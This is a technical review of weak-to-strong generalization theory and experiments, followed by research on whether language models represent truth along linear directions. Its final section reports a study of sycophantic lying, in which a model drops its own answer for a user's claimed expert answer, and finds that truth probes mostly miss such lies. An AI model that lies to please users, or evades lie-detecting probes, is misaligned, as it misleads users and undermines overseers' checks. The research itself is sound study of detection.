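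Suppose ten film reviews are all positive, but the supervisor labels two of them negative. The reviews form two groups of paraphrases, so a consistent student gives every review in a group the same label. The table shows the results when such a student fits the weak labels as closely as it can.

| Labels in group A | Labels in group B | Student's answers | Student's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 1 wrong | 4 right, 1 wrong | Both positive | 0 |
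| 8 right, 0 wrong | 0 right, 2 wrong | A positive, B negative | 2 |
| 7 right, 0 wrong | 1 right, 2 wrong | A positive, B negative | 3 |

The supervisor makes two mistakes in every row. In the first row, the student could copy a wrong label only by contradicting four right ones. In the second, it can copy the wrong labels without contradicting any right ones. In the third, two wrong labels outnumber a right one, and the student ends up worse than its supervisor. None of these results depends on how the student encodes "positive". Its features could encode the answer as an exclusive-or, provided the student can compute it.

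With yes/no answers, every disagreement between student and supervisor is either a correction or a new mistake. Let α be the supervisor's error rate, D the rate of disagreement and r the share of inputs on which the student corrects the supervisor. Then

student's error = α − r + (D − r) = α + D − 2r

So the student improves on its supervisor exactly when more than half of the disagreements are corrections. An experimenter can measure D without true labels, but not r, and this is where expansion helps. Take the correctly labelled inputs that the student also gets right, and suppose they make up a share v of all correctly labelled inputs. Expansion says that their neighbours include at least a share c·v of the wrongly labelled inputs. A consistent student gets those neighbours right too, so r is at least c·v·α. If c = 1 and the student is consistent everywhere, some algebra gives

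student's error ≤ (D − α) / (1 − 2α)

In the first row, c is 1 and D and α are both 0.2, so the bound is zero. In the other two rows, no wrongly labelled review has a neighbour that the student gets right, so c is zero. The bound is then the trivial α + D, which equals the student's error in both rows. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that agree with most neighbours on most inputs, under a stricter expansion condition.

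The theorem was tested on IMDb film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that compared how often "incredible" and "horrible" appeared, and the neighbours were machine-written paraphrases.

| Reviews | Estimated c | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

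The theory correctly separates the case with a gain from the case without one. A companion theorem covers reviews that contain neither word, which the rule leaves unlabelled. On these, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, below the theorem's bounds of 37% and 33%.

But this is only modest support. Estimating c required true labels, because the experimenter has to know which weak labels are wrong. The researchers also searched for the smallest c by trial and error, so the real value may be lower. The formula gives the bounds in the table if the student assigns the same label to all paraphrases of a text. The student was a linear classifier on frozen text embeddings, so the experiment didn't test the nonlinear case that the theorem allows.

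The theorem needs neighbouring inputs to have the same true answer, rather than the concept to be linearly decodable. If a supposed paraphrase drops a "not", the true answer changes, and a student that gives both sentences the same answer must be wrong on one of them.

### Weak labels as a way to choose a concept

Weak labels can also select a concept the student has already learned. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) models the student as a mixture of concepts, such as the personas in which a chatbot might answer. The supervisor applies the right concept but makes mistakes. In the paper's example, the supervisor is the language model Falcon-7B, which answers film questions in the style of a pirate but names the wrong actor.

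Fine-tuning on such answers, with regularization towards the original model, produces a blend of two biased models, and the paper proves a lower bound on the resulting error. It proposes instead placing some weakly labelled examples in the student's prompt, letting the student answer the remaining questions, and training on those answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 kept the pirate style and named the correct actor.

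In the paper's model, the weight on each concept shrinks exponentially with its total squared error on the examples in the prompt. Suppose two concepts start with equal weight, and the right one's predictions are off from each weak label by 1 while the other's are off by 2. After three examples the total errors are 3 and 12, so the right concept has e⁹, or about 8,100, times as much weight. The right concept can therefore get the most weight even if every label is wrong, as long as the labels fit it better than they fit the other concepts.

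The concepts in the proof are linear regressions on the input. The more important assumption is that the target is already in the mixture, so the student could produce the right behaviour given the right prompt. The proof also treats the examples in the prompt as independent evidence, which Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

### Linear in the gradient

The linear approximation to fine-tuning described earlier replaces the last layer's activations with the network's gradient. The gradient has one coordinate for every weight, so its span can be far larger than that of the activations.

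Consider a network with a single hidden unit:

output = k + a·ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

It starts with k = 0 and the other four weights at 1, and the target is x₁x₂. A probe on the hidden unit, even with a constant term, misses 95% of the target's mean square. But the gradient also contains g, g·x₁ and g·x₂, where g is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. The unit is inactive only when both bits are −1, so

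x₁x₂ = 1 + g·(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

The target is therefore exactly linear in the gradient. Under the approximation, the network can reach it by raising k by 1 and lowering b by 3.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output before training | Linear approximation after the change | Real network after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

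The real network outputs 1 everywhere because a change this large switches the hidden unit off. The approximation holds only for small changes. A very wide network can keep each unit's change small by spreading the total across many units.

Even when the approximation holds, it relaxes but does not remove the assumption of linear decodability. The formula for the exact gain still applies, with S now the span of the gradient's coordinates. In this example S contains every function of two bits, so a fully trained linear approximation could never improve on its supervisor. Wu and Sahai use the gradient to justify applying their linear theory to fine-tuning, but they still assume that the direction defining the true labels lies in the span of the student's features and in the span of the supervisor's.

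The evidence that language models fine-tune this way is mixed. In the RoBERTa study described earlier, the approximation held consistently on only some of the tasks. Moniri and Hassani cite that study as evidence that fine-tuning often stays in this regime, but they warn that fine-tuning can also leave it. They consider the larger gains that Burns and colleagues found when training the whole student, instead of only its last layer, a reason to look further.

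That comparison is inconclusive, though, because a network that stayed exactly linear in its gradient would also have more features available than a last-layer probe, and so could also produce larger gains. A better test would compare full fine-tuning with the linear approximation, as the RoBERTa study did. But that study used small training sets, while weak-to-strong experiments often use thousands of weak labels, so the weights may move more.

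### Learning a feature the supervisor lacks

Oliveira and Paquette analyse random-feature networks, in which the first layer stays fixed. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) train the first layer on the weak labels, starting from random weights, so the student has to learn its own features.

Each input consists of three patches in random order. Two contain signals related to the answer, and the third is noise. An easy signal for "yes" is always the same vector. A hard signal for "yes" is a vector v that appears sometimes as +v and sometimes as −v. The supervisor is linear and adds up its responses to the patches, so any positive response to +v comes with an equal negative response to −v. On inputs with only hard signals, it does no better than chance. The student has ReLU units and can use two of them together:

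ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|

If z is the response to v, this sum detects the signal whichever sign it has.

The student can learn the hard signal from a supervisor that can't learn it because some inputs contain both an easy signal and a hard one. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly using the easy signal, and the student learns the hard signal from those labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) had proposed this overlap as a general mechanism.

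In the simulations, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard signals and 30% had both. The supervisor scored 85.1%, close to the roughly 85% expected if it guesses on hard-only inputs. It almost always correctly labels inputs with both kinds, which contain one hard signal each, but it correctly labels only half of the hard-only inputs, which contain two. Hard signals therefore appear with the correct label about two-thirds of the time.

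What the student does with these labels depends on how many it has. When data are scarce, it can fit every weak label, right or wrong, by memorizing the noise patches. This may still leave it with good features. Oh and colleagues prove that its error on new inputs is small if the quantity

n·p²·m⁴ / (σ⁴·d)

is above a certain constant. Here n is the number of weak labels, p the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, m the length of the hard signal's vector, σ the size of the noise in each coordinate and d the number of coordinates per patch. In the simulations this quantity was about 0.5 with 75 weak labels, and the student stayed close to its supervisor's accuracy. With 2,000 labels it was 13.5, and the student did better than its supervisor.

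Below a second constant, the theorem implies the student's error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs. The supervisor's error is about 0.5 times that share, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a gain there.

When data are abundant, the student learns the signals before it memorizes the noise. The paper proves that at a suitable stopping time, the student gives the true answer on every training input, including mislabeled ones. In a simulation with 20,000 weak labels, the student reached nearly perfect test accuracy, then got worse with further training, a decline the paper does not prove.

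This pattern was weaker in a test on handwritten digits altered to contain easy signals, hard signals and noise. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4.0 points across the five runs, so each difference is uncertain.

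This is the most direct proof of a gain among the feature-learning results here. The student starts with no pretrained features, trains by gradient descent and becomes more accurate than its supervisor. The design of the network and the data helps. The ReLU units suit signals that change sign, the signals are perpendicular to one another, and inputs with both easy and hard signals must be common relative to inputs with only hard signals.

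### Why the starting point matters

In other work on feature learning, the student gets a head start from pretraining. The targets have the form F(θ·x), where x is Gaussian with d coordinates and θ is an unknown direction. The difficulty depends on F. Hermite polynomials split F into perpendicular parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, as products of bits did in the earlier examples. The lowest degree present is the information exponent, p. If p is 2 or more, the target is perpendicular to every linear function of the input, as exclusive-or is.

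Let z be the cosine of the angle between a student unit's weights and θ. When z is small, ordinary gradient training pulls the unit towards θ with a strength proportional to z^(p−1). A random unit starts with z around 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and p = 4, z starts at about 0.01, so z^(p−1) is about one millionth.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, adapt an earlier proof to show that a student with a random start makes essentially no progress as d grows, even with true labels, when p is at least 3 and the number of examples is proportional to d. They then model pretraining as finding the most prominent direction in unlabelled data. If this direction is close enough to θ, the student stays close to θ during weak training, and the bound on its distance from θ falls towards a floor that depends on the supervisor's bias.

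For three example functions, the proof requires a starting angle of at most 0.6° to 6.1°, depending on the function, but angles of up to about 50° worked in simulations. The theorem bounds the student's distance from the truth but does not compare it with the supervisor's. The student can represent the supervisor exactly, so the supervisor's own direction fits the weak labels at least as well as any other. In the simulations, students with a good start became more accurate than their supervisor but drifted back towards its error when training continued.

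### Already knowing the hard part

Moniri and Hassani give the student one direction in advance and let it learn another. Their target is the sum of an easy function of one direction (information exponent 1) and a hard function of another (a larger exponent). They compare this to conversation in an unfamiliar language, which needs vocabulary that is easy to learn but specific to the language, and reasoning that is hard to learn but transfers from other tasks.

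The supervisor starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on true labels, which aligns its first layer with the easy direction but not the hard one. The student's first layer is already aligned with the hard direction, as if from pretraining. After one gradient step on the weak labels, it is aligned with both.

The theorem proves that the student's first layer represents both directions, but not that the student has a lower test error. The layer already represented the hard direction at the start, and the weak labels contain almost no information about it. To predict better using that direction, the student would also need suitable output weights, and the theorem doesn't show how the student would get them.

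### Knowing the subspace but not the direction

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki assume less about pretraining. The true reward is a sum of several tasks, each depending on its own direction. The student has access to an s-dimensional subspace that contains the target task's direction, but not to the direction itself. A random start inside this subspace has an alignment of about 1/√s with the target direction, compared with about 1/√d for a random start in the full d-dimensional space.

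Two further techniques speed up training. First, the student generates its own inputs, nearly all of them in the subspace, and the supervisor labels them. Second, the student trains on r·eʳ instead of r, where r is the supervisor's output clipped to a narrow range. The expansion of r·eʳ includes r², which has a degree-2 part even when r doesn't. As a result, if the target function is even (unchanged when its input changes sign), the pull towards θ is proportional to z instead of z^(p−1).

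With these advantages, a constant fraction of the student's units for the target task align closely with the target direction after about s^(3/2) weak labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The simulation used d = 1,024, s = 128 and p = 4, so s^(3/2) is about 1,400. Training the supervisor on true labels takes on the order of d²·s labels by the paper's estimate, or about 130 million for these values, even when the supervisor starts in the right subspace.

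In the simulation, weak training brought the student's well-initialized units to an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction within 10,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on true labels, with inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, hadn't found that direction after 20 million steps. It also damaged the student's ability on a second task, whose direction had a cosine of 0.3 with the target's, by moving that task's units to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction. Under weak training, those units stayed aligned with their own task's direction.

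These advantages are in the number of samples and in retained abilities, not in accuracy on the target task. The theorem requires every unit of the supervisor to be closely aligned with the target direction already. The student's guaranteed alignment error can't fall below the largest of the supervisor's alignment error, the supervisor's output error and the share of inputs that come from other tasks. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses its supervisor in the sense that it learns the target direction and keeps its knowledge of other tasks, which the supervisor never had.

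The saving in samples counts the student's weak labels but not the true labels needed to train the supervisor. It comes from the choice of inputs and the transformed labels, so correct labels on the same inputs would work at least as well under the theorem.

The proof covers only the first layer, as Moniri and Hassani's does. Awano and Suzuki explain that adding the output layer would be difficult because fitting it to the weak labels would push the weights for all the other tasks towards zero, since those labels contain no signal about the other tasks. The feature x₂ lost its weight the same way in the earlier example with the target x₁ + x₂.

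## How linearly decodable were the target tasks in weak-to-strong experiments?

Burns and colleagues compared linear probes with full fine-tuning on a subset of their yes/no language tasks. A probe trained on true labels, using the final-layer activations of the unmodified strong model, averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on true labels averaged 82%. Chance is 50% on these tasks, so the probe achieved about two-thirds of fine-tuning's improvement over chance. Most of the tasks were therefore partly, but not completely, linearly decodable from the final activations.

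The researchers then fine-tuned the strong model on a weaker model's flawed labels, froze it, and trained a new linear probe on true labels. This probe averaged 78% accuracy, closing 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. Fine-tuning on the weak labels had made the true labels easier to decode linearly.

### What the extra six points mean

The 78% measures how accurately the task can be decoded linearly from the representation. The student fine-tuned on weak labels gave noticeably less accurate answers, although they also came from a linear layer on the same final activations. Better output weights therefore existed, but training on the weak labels didn't find them. In the terms used for linear students, fine-tuning seems to have reduced the nonlinear remainder ε while leaving some of the supervisor's errors in the output layer.

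Burns and colleagues compare this to an earlier finding that models fine-tuned on biased labels can give very biased answers and still represent the right concept linearly. They suggest fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then using a simpler probe-based method to elicit it. The second step would need something better than an ordinary probe trained on the same weak labels, which would probably reintroduce the supervisor's errors.

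Fine-tuning may also have raised accuracy from 72% to 78% by making an existing direction more prominent, without changing what is linearly decodable in principle. A probe on a large model has thousands of weights to fit, so with limited labels it can miss a direction that is present but not prominent. Training the probes on increasing numbers of true labels would help separate the two explanations. If the first probe eventually reached 78%, its lower accuracy was due to too few labels rather than a lack of linear decodability.

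The choice of layer matters too. These probes read only the activations just before the output layer, and a task could be more linearly decodable earlier in the network. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen-7B, their measure of representation overlap predicted student error less well when they computed it from last-layer activations, so they used activations from across the network instead.

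Burns and colleagues also tried to make a task more salient to the student without using labels. Before training the student on weak labels for chatbot preferences, they fine-tuned it to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which answers people had preferred. This improved the performance gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20%, even when the ceiling model had received the same extra training. They didn't report whether the preferences had become more linearly decodable, so greater salience may not mean greater linear decodability here.

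### Students that stay frozen

Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment on a subset of the language tasks with both the supervisor and the student frozen, training only new output layers. A frozen student can't make its representation more linear, so it is closer to the student in the theorems. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) without penalizing large weights, and stopped early based on agreement with held-out weak labels. The gains followed a similar pattern to those from fine-tuning, though fine-tuning gave better results overall.

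In their image experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were linear probes on two frozen DINO models, which had learned from unlabelled images. The researchers trained the probes on 40,000 ImageNet pictures that AlexNet had labelled and tested them on another 10,000.

| | ResNet-50 student | ViT-B/8 student |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy | 56.6% | 56.6% |
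| Student trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling: same probe, true labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Performance gap recovered | 58% | 42% |

Both students outperformed their supervisor, although even the better ceiling probe misclassified a quarter of the pictures. A gain therefore doesn't require the target to be almost perfectly decodable. Some of these errors may be due to the small training set, which had about 40 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

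The ViT's representation suited the task much better, with a ceiling 11.2 points higher than the ResNet's, but its advantage under weak supervision was only 3.5 points. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a larger linear span can capture more of the supervisor's errors as well as more of the truth. The comparison is imperfect because the ResNet probes were trained for 20 epochs and the ViT probes for five.

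Burns and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the damage that fine-tuning does to pretrained features. One trains a linear probe first and then fine-tunes all the layers. The other, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), restricts the change in each layer's weights to a low-rank matrix. Neither improved on ordinary fine-tuning in preliminary tests without thorough tuning, so these tests don't show that limiting the damage would increase fine-tuning's advantage over probes.

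### Weakly trained probes on Llama 3

Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tested two open-weight models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. They started with 25 language datasets and excluded four on which the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. The student, fine-tuned with LoRA, outperformed its supervisor on all of the remaining 21.

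They also trained two kinds of probe on the weak labels, using activations from layer 16 of 32 in the pretrained Llama. One was logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a penalty on large weights. The other labelled each input according to its 50 nearest neighbours among the training activations. Both did worse than the fine-tuned student on many datasets, sometimes very badly, and better on a few. Changing the penalty or the number of neighbours did not clearly help. Middle layers worked slightly better than early or late ones, which is some reason to doubt that Burns and colleagues' final-layer probes found all the linear structure in their models.

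Nonlinear encoding can't fully explain these failures. The nearest-neighbour probe, which isn't linear, could in principle have detected a concept that logistic regression misses, but it also did poorly. Both probes learned from weak labels, so their low scores reflect both what the probes couldn't express and the errors they copied from the supervisor. Separating the two would require training probes on the same layer with true labels.

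EleutherAI also tried to improve the training data with the probes. In one test it dropped the 10% of examples on which a probe disagreed most strongly with the weak labels. In another it replaced the weak labels with the probe's predictions. Ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning did better than either. The middle-layer probes were therefore not a generally reliable guide to which weak labels were wrong.

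### Does decodability predict the student's success?

In newer work, Yao and colleagues measured decodability before training students on weak labels and tested whether it predicted the results. The students were 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. Smaller models, such as the one-billion-parameter members of the same families, supplied 4,000 weak labels per task. The tasks were to predict which of two chatbot answers people would find more helpful, or which was less harmful.

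The earliest versions failed to outperform their supervisors. Later ones improved, then levelled off and fluctuated. The accuracy of last-layer probes trained on true labels followed a similar pattern. The table shows how much of the variation in student accuracy each measure explained (R²). The probe figures cover the first 50 versions of each model.

| Student and task | Probe accuracy | Pretraining loss |
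|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four cases and tied in the other. But many things improve together early in pretraining, so a correlation over that period can't show that linear decodability causes the gain. It is also unclear how much the students' representations changed, because the paper describes the students both as linear output layers on a frozen model and as fine-tuned models. If the model was frozen, the correlation is less surprising, because the student and the probe would be the same kind of classifier on the same activations, trained on different labels.

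In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested full fine-tuning on eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took 70 relations that the models already knew, such as the continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. If "Europe" became "crab", a model fine-tuned to answer "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data. The model never saw the replacement rule or the original relation during fine-tuning.

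Within each model, the accuracy of a linear probe for the original relation correlated with success on the held-out cases at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after accounting for how well the model could recall the relation, how many answers and training subjects the relation had, and how common its subjects were in pretraining text. Every model answered its training cases perfectly, so when a relation didn't generalize, the model had memorized the examples.

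This is stronger evidence that linearity matters in practice than the theorems alone could provide, because fine-tuning changed every weight and could have exploited nonlinear structure. The models' mistakes also suggest that linearity matters. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong new word, the original answer corresponding to that word was more often among the linear probe's top choices than among the pretrained model's.

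The probe used only the 16 most prominent directions in the activations, so its accuracy measures decodability along those directions. This is a stricter condition than linear decodability, and closer to what early stopping and regularization require.

But all the labels in this experiment were correct, so while Mehri and Schütze show which relations a model can extend from a few good examples, they don't show whether a student would avoid learning a supervisor's errors. Some relations also had as few as 25 training subjects, whereas weak-to-strong experiments often use thousands of examples, which may help fine-tuning build a missing feature. That could be why fine-tuning in the OpenAI experiments did much better than a probe on the original representation.

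### Is the remainder small enough for the theorems?

These studies report accuracy or similar scores, while the theorems use ε, a mean squared error. Li and Cai tested their formula for the gain only on synthetic data. Accuracy still puts a lower limit on ε. If the true answers are coded as +1 and −1, each answer with the wrong sign adds at least 1 to the total squared error, so ε can't be smaller than the error rate of the most accurate linear classifier.

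If 72% is close to the best accuracy that any linear classifier can achieve on a task, then ε is at least 0.28, and the 4ε rule guarantees a gain only if the misfit is above 1.12. But when the weak labels lie between −1 and +1, the misfit is at most 1, because the student could always output zero. The rule therefore can't guarantee a gain on any task where no linear classifier exceeds 75%, whatever the supervisor.

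The real ε is probably well above this minimum, because an uncertain answer adds to the squared error even when its sign is right. Suppose the best linear fit is calibrated, so that its output always equals the average true answer among inputs that receive that output. Its accuracy then limits ε to a fairly narrow range:

| Accuracy of the best linear fit | ε | Misfit needed to guarantee a gain |
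|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.56 to 0.81 | Impossible |
| 78% | 0.44 to 0.69 | Impossible |
| 90% | 0.20 to 0.36 | Above 0.80, or impossible |
| 95% | 0.10 to 0.19 | Above 0.40 to 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.02 to 0.04 | Above 0.08 to 0.16 |

On these assumptions, the average language task that Burns and colleagues probed was far outside the range where the 4ε rule could help. Individual tasks with very accurate probes could still be inside it, and 72% may understate the accuracy a probe could reach with more labels or at a better layer. But the rule could help only if the remainder were several times smaller than the average suggests.

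The frozen students improved on their supervisors anyway. By the exact formula, a gain requires only that the part of the supervisor's squared error outside the student's span exceed ε. A supervisor that answers +1 or −1 and is right 60% of the time has a squared error of 1.6, since each wrong answer is off by 2. With ε between 0.56 and 0.81, about 35% to 50% of that error must lie outside the span. This is quite possible for a poor supervisor, but the probe results don't guarantee it. Some of the gain could also come from less confident answers rather than more correct ones, as it did with the majority-vote supervisor.

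The remainder looks smaller if the target is redefined as the fine-tuned ceiling model's answers, much as Mulgund and Pabbaraju replaced the true labels with their best student's predictions. A linear classifier that agreed with an 82%-accurate model on more than 90% of questions would be more than 72% accurate. So if 72% is the linear limit, ε for the new target is at least 0.10, and the misfit needed is at least 0.40. A misfit that large is possible, but this argument gives only a lower bound on ε, and the theorem requires an upper bound.

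An experimenter could get much closer to an upper limit by training a probe on plentiful true labels and reporting its squared error on new examples. But that figure would apply only to a student restricted to the same layer as the probe. For full fine-tuning with small updates, the relevant remainder is the part of the target outside the gradient's span, which none of these experiments measured.

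## Do language models represent truth along a linear direction?

Linear probes can classify simple factual statements as true or false from the activations of many large language models. It is much less clear that a single direction represents truth for all kinds of statements. A probe that works perfectly on one kind can fail on another, or rank true statements below false ones.

### How to train a truth probe

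*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses a typical method. Its simplest dataset has 1,594 statements like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false.

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers, reads each statement. At each layer the researchers record the 4,096 activations at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole statement.
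2. They subtract the average activation vector and fit a logistic regression to 1,116 of the statements. Its weight vector, w, is the truth direction for that layer. A statement with activations h gets the score w·h.
3. They score the other 478 statements.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. At 0, every false statement outranks every true one, so the direction separates the two groups but has the wrong sign. On the city statements, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards.

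*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses an even simpler probe that needs no optimization. Its direction is the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones. The probe classified statements about as well as logistic regression, and changing activations along its direction affected the model's answers more than changing them along logistic regression's direction.

This structure depends on the model's trained weights, not just on the probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 when Llama-3.1-8B had random weights, and all four scored 1.0 when it had its trained weights.

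Wording doesn't explain the results either, at least on most of these datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the words of city statements and their negations, then tested it on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. The classifier got 50% right, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 96% and 99% on the same test with two sizes of Llama 2.

A probe might detect how probable a text is under the model instead of whether it is true, and the two can differ. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. For the negated Spanish statements, truth had a correlation of −0.89 with the log-probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to the text, so a probe that tracked probability would have failed badly on them.

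Nonlinear probes have not done better than linear ones on simple statements. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that small neural networks were less accurate than logistic regression. These networks can compute anything a linear probe can, so their lower accuracy must come from training difficulties. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that linear probes miss some information about truth, but it gives no evidence that they miss much.

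### The trouble with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. In work separate from the weak-to-strong experiments, Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues looked for a truth direction without using labels. Their method takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, called contrast pairs, and finds a direction along which the statements in each pair are far apart.

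Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) objected that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark added that the contrast-pair probes had similar problems. Both kinds of probe might have found something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

The France and Spain table shows how this can happen. h₂ (truth ignoring any "not") and T (truth as written) are equal for every affirmative sentence and opposite for every negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences therefore receives the same labels whether it is meant to learn h₂ or T.

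Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, like T, separates true from false sentences whether or not they contain "not". The other, like h₂, separates true from false affirmative sentences but reverses the labels on negated ones.

A short calculation shows when a probe will reverse. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, and the activations are G·T along the general one and P·h₂ along the polarity-dependent one. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative sentences then gives, up to scale,

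score = G²·T + P²·h₂

On negated sentences, h₂ = −T, so the score is (G² − P²)·T. The probe classifies these sentences correctly if G is larger than P and reverses their labels if P is larger.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, they explained about a third each, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. As the calculation would predict, probes trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10, then worked well in the middle layers. (These were logistic probes, for which the formula is only a guide.)

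Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition between layers, since Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12. I think this conclusion is compatible with the original reply to Levinstein and Herrmann. A direction for truth as written can exist even where affirmative training data lead a probe to a different one. When the training data include both affirmative and negated sentences, T and h₂ are different labels, so the probe can distinguish them. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built on the two-dimensional finding separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

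Model capability matters as well as depth. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations:

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

They conclude that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the language models, not the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as successful transfer, so the six successes don't establish that the probes were accurate.

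Replacing "larger" with "smaller" can reverse a probe's predictions, just as adding "not" can. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and tested them on "x is smaller than y". According to *How High Is 0.6?*, accuracy was 7% on Llama-2-13B and 55% on Llama-2-70B, so the larger model removed most of the reversal but left the probe close to guessing. A classifier using only the words got 0%, presumably because a large first number makes "larger" statements likely to be true and "smaller" statements likely to be false.

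### From single facts to questions and counting

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and found that they transferred to several other kinds of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe scored above chance both on pairs of statements joined by "and" and on pairs joined by "or", though the "and" pairs were generally easier. The probes also transferred to exam and trivia questions.

The transfer to questions was useful but far from reliable. The model generated 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55% of all the answers were correct. The researchers kept the 80% of answers that a probe classified as true, and 64% of those were correct. These figures imply that the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones.

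Poulis and colleagues made statements harder in small steps while keeping the subject matter the same. Probes trained on single facts about cities transferred to negated facts and to two facts joined by "and", but not to counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Training on a two-city version didn't help, because the model can check that version by comparing two facts. That probe scored 0.57 on the five-city statements, while one trained on them directly scored 0.82.

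Even 0.82 is well below the near-perfect scores on single facts. Arithmetic showed a similar decline. Probes could tell correct from incorrect sums with one operation. But with three operations and the question "Is the following correct?" in front, a probe trained and tested on the same task scored only 0.59. The model may not have computed the answer, or it may encode the answer nonlinearly or somewhere other than the last position in the text, the only one the researchers probed.

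The truth direction also depends on the prompt. For single facts, negated facts and facts joined by "and", adding that question to the prompt made the best truth direction almost perpendicular to the one without it. For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register left the truth direction largely intact, while negation and changing the data source caused real failures.

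### Lies that please the user

The tests above vary a statement's topic or form. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) also varies what counts as true and why a model might give a false answer. The study used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others and to most of the earlier tests of lying that the researchers tried.

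Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth failed on sycophantic lying, where a model adopts a user's preferred answer that it would otherwise reject. Their AUROC was only about 0.55. To collect examples, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions without any context, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, that counted as a lie. The researchers paired each lie with a case in which the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original one.

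The score was similarly low on what the researchers call expectation-inverted lying. Here the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a false statement is what the user expects and a true one counts as the lie. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would score 0 on these labels, so a score near 0.55 means that the probes did not consistently track either literal truth or the user's expectation.

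A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. The researchers infer that some truth directions work across every domain tested, some in a few, and some in only one. A probe trained in a single domain can combine several of these directions and therefore transfer poorly, even though a more general direction exists.

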